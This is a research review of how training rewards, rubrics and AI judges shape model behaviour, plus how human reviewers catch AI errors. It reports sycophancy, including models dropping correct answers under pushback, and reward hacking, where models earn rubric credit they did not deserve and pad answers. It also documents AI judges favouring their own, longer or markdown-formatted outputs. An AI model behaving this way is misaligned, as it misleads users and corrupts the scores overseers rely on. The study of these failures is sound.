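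Kalai and colleagues tested how grading affects the appeal of a simple safeguard, using four leading models of late 2025 and the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With the safeguard, each model answered a question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty for wrong answers they tried, including zero.

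The models also answered too often when they were told the penalty for a wrong answer. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on fewer than three quarters of the questions it answered, although it was instructed to answer only when its confidence was above that level.

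The threshold rule is proved and the overconfidence is measured, but the claim that leaderboards cause the overconfidence rests on an argument about incentives. Nobody in this work trained the same model under both grading schemes to see whether the hallucination rate changed. GPT-5-mini also shows that a developer can build a model that declines to answer, with a small loss of accuracy.

Other evidence suggests that confidence grows in the later stages of training while accuracy mostly does not. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five lineages, from the base model to the released one, on multiple-choice questions. Post-training (all training after pretraining) made the log-odds gap between a model's preferred answer and the runner-up two to twenty times as large. Accuracy changed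 by only a few points on three of the four question sets, and by up to 17 on the fourth. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 89% and nearly 100%, well above their accuracy. These were mostly small models that answered without reasoning first, though the pattern also held at up to 72 billion parameters.

A confidence penalty is less useful for judgement tasks. If a model assigns 75% confidence to the claim that a chart is clear, an examiner can't test that figure until people have said which charts are clear.

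### What training on checked answers improves

When a program compares the last line of a solution with an answer key, a clear solution and a muddled one earn the same reward if both reach the right answer. Training on this reward makes the model better at reaching the right answer. It may also improve the explanation as a side effect, if clear working helps the model get there.

The check can also encourage guessing. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained some of their models with a checker that gave 1 point for a matching answer, gave 0 for a wrong one, and deducted half a point if it found no final answer. Declining to give a final answer therefore scored worse than guessing wrong.

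Yin and colleagues wanted to find out how far training on checkable problems improves other work. Earlier comparisons had changed the problems and the type of reward together, so nobody could tell which mattered. They varied the two separately, starting each run from the same 4-billion-parameter base model and giving it 5,000 prompts. They tested the trained models on mathematics and on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation, where an AI judge compared their replies with another model's.

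| Training after pretraining | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths problems, checked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths problems, scored by a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Skill does carry over from one kind of task to another. A model that practised only mathematics with checked answers became much better at conversation. This wasn't simply the effect of seeing tidy solutions, since a model that learned by imitating worked solutions scored only 5.2% on AlpacaEval. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which training on reasoning also helped with tasks that don't seem to require reasoning.

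However, the gain is much smaller than the one from the reward model. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 maths problems. The model trained on conversation, without an answer key, did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics.

I would not read the last row of the table as proof of good judgement.

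A reward model and an AI judge may rate the same kinds of answers highly, which would inflate the score, and writing conversational replies that a judge rates highly is very different from choosing a research project. The study also used small models, and training on checked answers may affect the largest models differently.

Developers have tried to extend automated checking to more tasks. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) points out that several such attempts used only questions with answers of about ten words. The 2025 multiple-choice method turns an open-ended task into a choice between given responses. A program can mark that choice, but only after someone has decided which response is better.

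### How ratings teach a model to agree

A reward model learns from raters, who have preferences besides accuracy. The best-documented result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

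Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. In the idealised form of this training, the model multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, training with $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With $\beta=2$ it agrees 76% of the time. If correction scored one point higher instead, training with $\beta=1$ would reduce agreement to 14%.

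So it matters a great deal which answer the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, agreement had the higher average score. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

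These reward models favoured the truth on most questions, a fact missing from the usual summary that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Where they favoured agreement, the raters may have found it more supportive or shared the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this. Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false belief, and one point would be exactly enough in the example above. They would need a program that reliably detects such agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

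Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy is two behaviours with different origins. In the first, the prompt contains a claim, such as "I think the answer is B", and the model leans towards it. Every base model they tested did this, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger with a record of being wrong. Base models have only been pretrained, so this behaviour must come from pretraining.

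In the second, the model answers correctly and the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user named a wrong alternative, the released models adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Several models dropped firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones, so they can't have been weighing the objection against what they had learned.

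Training on preference ratings can clearly amplify sycophancy, but it isn't the only source. In the Tülu-3 lineage, sycophancy was most frequent after the model had learned to imitate example answers and before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 lineage, sycophancy grew at every stage.

Human reviewers often check an answer by asking the model whether it is sure. This check is nearly useless, because a model changing its answer is only weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

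### What happens when training pushes a score too far

Even if raters did not favour flattery, reward models would still have a more general weakness, *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained raises its score while the quality the score is meant to measure declines. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues showed that quality falls after a certain amount of training against a learned reward model. They measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for the truth.

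Selection alone explains part of this. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error vary equally across answers. If both follow a bell curve, on average half of a top-scoring answer's lead over the average answer is error. That makes the score misleading but doesn't make the answers worse. Quality starts to fall when whatever raises the score also harms the answer, as when longer answers score higher but the extra length is padding or mistakes.

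Developers can average the scores of several reward models or stop training early. To decide when to stop, they need a better measure than the reward model's score, and on a judgement task that usually means having a person assess the output.

### Rubrics as a replacement for a single score

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced the single score with a rubric written for each prompt. An AI judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets the first and third, the reward is 0.7. A developer can read a rubric and see what it rewards, which nobody can do with a reward model's parameters. Rubrics also extend reinforcement learning to medicine, law and other fields where answers vary too much for an answer key.

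Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak AI judge and once with a strong one, and had three leading models from different developers check the results. Every 25 training steps, they counted how often all three checkers agreed that the model hadn't met the criteria for which it had newly earned credit.

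With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, the model was mostly learning to get credit it hadn't earned. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

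The strong judge produced real gains by one outside measure. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until training ended. The model trained with the weak judge peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain.

But a judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare the medical model from the strong-judge run with the same model before training. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for concision, 1.1 points lower for relevance and 0.85 points lower for accuracy.

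The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be bloated, misleading or slightly false. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider. A model can meet it by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer.

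Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is a correlation. They didn't retrain the model with a better-balanced rubric. The comparison shows that the same models reach opposite verdicts with and without a rubric, but all the judges were AI models with biases of their own, so it doesn't show what doctors would have preferred.

Researchers have since proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random from the reward at each training step, so that the model can't concentrate on the same weaknesses throughout. Removing 30 to 50% worked best. RubricArmor repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge to see exactly when a model began to exploit them, which is hard to tell in ordinary training (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based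 Reinforcement Learning*).

These methods make a rubric harder to exploit, but a person or model still has to detect bloat in an answer before anyone can add a criterion against it.

### Missing context and slow feedback

A model may also choose badly because it lacks information that a colleague would have. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such errors. If a user asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be true but wrong for that user, and nothing in the question or the answer reveals the misunderstanding.

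Workplaces are full of such hidden context. A new designer learns from rejected drafts, overheard complaints and seeing a chart confuse an important client. Hardly any of this is written down, so it isn't in the training text or the instructions. Missing context is a plausible explanation but can't be a complete one, because the model that made Epoch's overcrowded chart had many examples of the house style to learn from.

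Feedback on judgement is also slow and scarce. Each of the main training runs by Yin and colleagues scored about 61,000 answers in roughly three hours on one machine. A research group that starts twenty projects a year, and learns a year later which were worth doing, would need about 3,000 years to collect that many verdicts. The verdicts would also be less reliable, since a good project can fail through bad luck.

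People cope with scarce feedback partly by learning a lot from each experience, and current models seem to be poor at this. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch found little evidence that they improved with practice. A released model's weights don't change until its developer trains it again, so it can carry lessons into the next attempt only as notes or other text in its prompt.

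One board game is weak evidence, and newer models have come out since. Claude Opus 5.5's success at TasteVal suggests that models can learn from results within a single task, even if they don't apply what they learned to another. No study has isolated the effect of missing context, so this explanation for poor judgement remains a conjecture.

### Whether the gap is only a shortage of data

A more optimistic view is that models are weaker at judgement than at checkable problems only because developers have had millions of checkable problems to train them on and comparatively few expert verdicts on open-ended work. If so, the gap should close as developers pay for more verdicts.

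The experiments by Yin and colleagues give this view some support. Most of the gain on checkable tasks had appeared after 1,000 prompts, while open-ended quality kept improving with more conversation prompts and longer training, so it hadn't reached its limit. The view also predicts the rapid rise in Epoch's best score on its own work, although outsiders don't know what changed in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues had more than 12,000 medical prompts with rubrics, but further training against them made the answers worse by the judges' overall verdict. This is evidence against the idea that more data is enough. More data helps only if its scores reward the right thing, and reliable scores for open-ended work are expensive because they depend on careful experts. A shortage of reliable scores is a more serious problem than a shortage of prompts, which a model can easily generate.

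Some standards may not be learnable from general data. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can know it only by having seen it. A firm's preference for one kind of chart may be partly arbitrary in the same way, and verdicts from any number of other firms wouldn't reveal it. Other parts of judgement, such as suspecting the set-up when many runs return no results, are general and should carry over to other workplaces. Researchers could measure how much of judgement is of each kind by training a model on expert verdicts from some organisations and testing it on work for others.

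## How reliably AI models grade open-ended work

An AI judge is a language model that scores or ranks its own or another model's outputs. Developers use AI judges to compare and train models, and companies use them to check work that no program can mark. Their main attraction is low cost. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 for two AI judges to score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

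When grading professional work against detailed criteria, good AI judges now agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. They do much worse on fiction. When two answers are close in quality, the verdict can depend on which answer comes first, which is longer, which has bullet points, or which the judge wrote.

### How an AI judge works

An AI judge grades from a prompt that contains the task, the output and usually the criteria. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) told each judge that it was an expert US physician and gave it eight models' answers to a doctor's question, without naming the models. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. It then ranked the eight answers from best to worst by its overall clinical judgement.

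Scoring 100 outputs separately takes 100 calls to a judge, but comparing every pair takes 4,950. However, scores often separate outputs less clearly than rankings do. In the medical study, the lowest-ranked model came near the bottom of most rankings but still received 66% of the available points.

When an AI model compares two answers, it may favor the one presented first, so a careful user asks twice, reversing the order the second time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) kept a verdict only if the model chose the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

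A language model's output also varies by chance, so some users repeat the same comparison several times and take the average or the majority. This reduces random variation but not consistent bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it repeated a comparison, yet it had the strongest bias towards answers in one position.

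### How researchers test a judge

Researchers usually give the judge work that experts have already graded and count how often the verdicts match. This raw agreement can mislead, because two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time on a choice between two answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

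If a judge agrees with an expert on 80% of cases, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. This means the judge achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. The same 80% agreement can be worthless if both graders pass most essays. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of essays would agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), so a judge that agreed on 80% would do slightly worse than chance.

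Correcting for chance agreement can reveal differences between judges with similar raw agreement rates. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority preference of three experts on 75.3% of samples and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%. Their kappas, which adjust for chance, were 0.44 and 0.27, so chance could explain more of Gemini's agreement.

Norman and colleagues report a large gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies or called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of the 21 judges, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation, can explain only part of the gap, because 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77 with the paper's own chance figure of about one in three. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and kappa seems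 to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges disagreeing with people about when two replies are equally good.

The choice of test also changes which judge looks best. JudgeBench has 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench. Among three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o scored 0.31 on JudgeBench, GPT-4.1 scored 0.49 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, but all three scored about 0.45 on MT-Bench. Newer models may have become better at recognising correct answers but no better at predicting what people like, or people's preferences may be too inconsistent for any improvement to show.

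### When the experts disagree

Disagreement among experts limits how much can be learned by comparing an AI's judgements with theirs. In a small experiment in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while an AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time.

If one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability $p$, then two experts agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 58% when $p$ is 0.7. A perfect judge would then agree with an individual expert only 70% of the time, so 68% is close to the maximum. With ten pairs the estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%.

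The calculation also assumes that experts make independent mistakes. If polished writing misled all of them, a judge that was misled in the same way would score higher than one that wasn't. Agreement with experts can show that a judge is as good as they are, but not that it is better.

Experts disagree even about decisions they take very seriously. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Both times, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

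High average agreement with experts can also hide failure on the cases that matter most. If five essays in a hundred are outstanding, a judge that calls those five mediocre but matches the experts on the rest has 95% agreement, yet it would be useless for awarding a prize. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), four models graded 1,200 student answers. Their grades broadly followed the experts', but the distributions differed most near the top of the range.

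Unusual work also causes problems, because a model may rely on what is normally true of similar texts. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 attributed it correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but three models usually attributed it to an adult. Those three did no better than chance over the whole task, yet reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. The study used only three texts and tested guessing age rather than grading, but a model that mistakes formality for maturity could easily misjudge a good essay in an unexpected style.

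### Order, length and style

The effect of answer order depends heavily on the judge and on how close the answers are. Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pairs in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical answers, with "tie" as an option, and found almost no preference for either position.

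The effect was much larger in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which made judges choose between news summaries that were very similar in length and content. Reversing the order of the summaries changed which one won in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Choosing at random would change the winner in 50% of pairs. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could switch their preference from the first summary to the second.

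A judge model that shows little order bias on one task may show more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned toward one position by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but on a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdicts depended on the order for 908 pairs, and for 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Scoring outputs one at a time doesn't completely solve the problem, because judges can also be sensitive to the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) addresses this by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

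Longer answers often rank higher. When Zarei and colleagues compared first-draft summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, though winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. The figure fell to 57% when they held every summary to a tenth of its article's length. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. Some of that rise may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be more complete.

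Soumik tested whether AI judges reward padding by writing pairs of answers in which one was nearly three times as long but no better, so a fair judge would call a tie. Each judge's bias score is the share of pairs on which it chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred concise answers. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges usually chose it.

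Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no connection between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, including all five that Soumik tested. Soumik's test is better evidence of bias, because its pairs differed in little besides length, while the MT-Bench replies differed in many ways. Norman and colleagues also warn against concluding from a single prompt that judges no longer favour longer replies.

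Formatting had an even larger effect. Soumik gave AI judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On 30 of these pairs, the same four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The human check is small, but the difference is too large to be explained by markdown being easier to read. None of these experiments varied how confident an answer sounded while keeping its content the same, so it is less clear how much a confident tone affects AI judges' ratings.

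### Self-preference

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own output above work of equal or better quality. To measure it, researchers have to separate this bias from a correct preference for better work. For example, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus 5 first, so its preference may have been correct.

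Yang and colleagues did this by comparing answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two outside judges, from OpenAI and Google, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good rival, in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. From this rate, Yang and colleagues subtracted how often the same model firmly chose a pre-selected answer when neither was its own:

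$$\text{self-preference} = \text{own-answer rate} - \text{baseline rate}$$

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured others', and three had no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself, at −22.9 points.

Greater capability did not reduce self-preference. Of the thirteen models that could reliably tell a much better answer from a worse one, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four favoured others by more than eight, and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 22.6 points, compared with 2.4 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324.

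The main weakness of this method is that AI judges decided which answers were equal. Three human experts grouped answers by quality as a check, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. Yang and colleagues intended the subtraction to remove general style preferences, but it can't do this completely. A model that writes bulleted lists and rates them highly will choose its own answers more often than the baseline, even if it would rate the same list just as highly from another model.

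*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that most reported self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty about which answer is better, rather than from a bias towards their own. A judge that got a maths problem wrong may also fail to recognise a correct answer, even when another model wrote the wrong answer it is compared with. The researchers repeated such comparisons, replacing the judge's own answer with another model's wrong or inferior one. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference.

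Some bias remained, and it did not shrink as models grew. Among six Qwen 2.5 models tested on open-ended instructions, the bias was zero or slightly negative for the three smallest, 4.9 points for the model with 7 billion parameters, 9.2 for the one with 14 billion and 11.9 for the one with 32 billion. These results cover only one family of older models, but they support the finding by Yang and colleagues that stronger judges aren't necessarily less biased.

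Ansari and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, by having different models judge the same answers. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, so knowing who wrote the answers didn't cause it. The judges more likely responded to familiar style or reasoning.

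Rankings and scores can give opposite impressions of the same judge. On the five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known whose rankings were more accurate. However, it would be surprising if all eight judges were right about their own answers and wrong about everyone else's. In Epoch's newest tests, models preferred their own output to better human work, which also suggests that self-preference persists.

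### Which remedies work

Clear criteria make grading more consistent. In the Linux exams, a structured rubric improved agreement with human graders for all four models. But criteria don't stop a model from favouring its own work. In the medical study, the average self-preference was 1.22 places with criteria and 1.26 without.

Soumik had AI judges score each criterion and reason step by step before giving a verdict, then repeat the process with the two answers in reverse order. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, reached 71.0% at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained little, so users need to test the method on the particular judge they plan to use.

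Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. LongCat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction in the other three must have been less than 20%.

Judges also need to be able to rate two answers as equally good. Zarei and colleagues offered "equal" as an option and asked judges to reflect on each criterion before choosing. The share of pairs that received conflicting verdicts when the answers were shown in reverse order fell by between 44% and 65%. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, because a judge that always chose "equal" would never contradict itself.

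Giving the judge a reference answer to compare against helps most when there is one right answer, since the judge may otherwise mark down a good response for taking a different approach. Reference answers don't remove self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that can read images as well as text, and found that reference answers changed the size of the bias but every judge still favoured its own output.

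Panels of judges are a popular remedy, but adding judges can make the grades less accurate. If three judges were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 84% of the time. In the research tests, GPT-5-Thinking alone agreed with experts 75.3% of the time, while the majority of three AI judges agreed with them 69.2% of the time. The other judges were weaker, and models often make the same mistakes. With 100 samples, chance could also explain part of the difference. Panels do reduce the effect of a judge favouring its own answer. If one judge in a panel of eight ranks its own answer 1.22 places too high, the average rank moves by only about 0.15 places.

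### Where AI judges match human raters

AI judges do best on factual answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer on about 96% of JudgeBench items, even with their built-in reasoning limited or switched off. But six of the 21 judges were right less than 70% of the time, so these results don't apply to every AI judge.

Three studies of professional documents compared how well an AI judge agreed with experts with how well experts agreed with each other. *PRBench* (2025) had judges decide whether answers to difficult professional questions met criteria written by experts. *RECITE* (2026) had judges rate revised eligibility criteria from 0 to 4. The third is the comparison of research reports in *The Alien Space of Science*.

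| Work | Measure | AI judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional questions (*PRBench*) | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Eligibility criteria (*RECITE*) | Weighted kappa | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.82 |
| Research reports (*The Alien Space of Science*) | Raw agreement | 68% | 58% |

On this evidence, an AI judge can stand in for an additional expert rater on work like this without much loss of consistency. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for business cases, although the correlation between automated and human scores was a modest 0.54. Agreement also depends on the grading format. The judge in *RECITE* had a kappa of only 0.29 when it had to judge each revision acceptable or not, because a yes-or-no verdict gives no credit for being nearly right. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), by contrast, agreement was about 20 points higher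 with yes-or-no grading than with three levels, but the study graded many narrow criteria, for which partial credit is often ambiguous.

AI models grade creative writing much less reliably. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people and an AI judge rated 100 stories by people and 100 by AI without being told who wrote them. People rated the two groups almost equally creative, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The AI judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its scores couldn't identify the best AI story. On the human stories, its ratings for surprise barely correlated with people's ratings. Its ratings matched theirs most closely for elaboration, which depends partly on how much detail a story contains.

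Tutone and colleagues tested only one openly available judge, and other results are more encouraging. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), an AI judge's novelty scores helped predict which of two texts expert writers would prefer.

The choice of readers who set the standard also matters. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that expert writers preferred human imitations of famous authors to imitations by prompted models 82.7% of the time, while ordinary readers preferred the AI versions. After the models were trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions 62% of the time. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), trained writers agreed with one another about writing quality with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. An AI judge could easily be more consistent than those general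 readers without being a good critic.

AI systems can already find faults in scientific papers better than some human reviewers. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI added an AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers under full review. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions.

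Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a composite of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Part of this lead may exist because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms. They averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8, and a person who submitted only their best five would probably have scored higher.

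The AI reviewers' most common mistakes came from not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long papers and their supplementary files, and treating minor problems as serious. Two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less that is new than a second human does.

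## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

The case for having a person check AI output rests on three claims. People and AI systems make mistakes on different cases, so a person can catch what the system gets wrong. People know the context and standards that the system lacks. And a person, unlike a program, can be held responsible if something goes wrong.

All three claims are partly true. In the experiments below, reviewers caught about 80% of the slips they could find by comparing the output with its source, but only 30 to 40% of errors that required knowledge they lacked. Experts seem to do better in their own field, although wrong advice affects them too. Responsibility gives people a reason to check, but there is little evidence that it makes them better at checking.

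### When overruling the system helps

A reviewer who replaces an AI system's answer with their own may fix a mistake or spoil a correct answer. The effect on accuracy is

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share of cases overruled}\times(\text{person's accuracy}-\text{system's accuracy})$$

where both accuracies refer only to the cases that the person overrules. An override therefore helps only if the person is right more often than the system on the cases where they disagree.

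Suppose every case has two possible answers, the system is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26% of cases, and the reviewer will be right in fewer than a third of those. If the reviewer overruled the system whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 80%, the reviewer's own rate. If somebody could always tell which of the two was right, accuracy would rise to 98%, since both are wrong on only 2% of cases.

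Even when people and AI systems make different mistakes, the reviewer has to know when to trust their own answer. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve the results by overruling it only where they have good reason to.

Review can easily make results worse. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, flagged 56 wrong outputs and 92 correct ones. If these were yes-or-no answers and the reviewer reversed every one they flagged, they would correct 56 errors and introduce 92, so accuracy would fall from 92% to 88.4%. If a flag just sends the output back for a second look, false alarms only waste time. The risk is greatest where the system is much more accurate than the reviewer, as Microsoft's was on simulated diagnoses.

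### Sensitivity and leniency

A catch rate can fall for two reasons. The reviewer may have become worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or may now want stronger evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and that the reviewer flags everything above some cut-off. Suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, equally wide but higher up the scale, for wrong ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity:

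$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. For a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, $z(0.70)$ is 0.52 and $z(0.10)$ is −1.28, so the difference, $d'$, is about 1.8. A reviewer with a $d'$ of zero would flag correct outputs as often as wrong ones.

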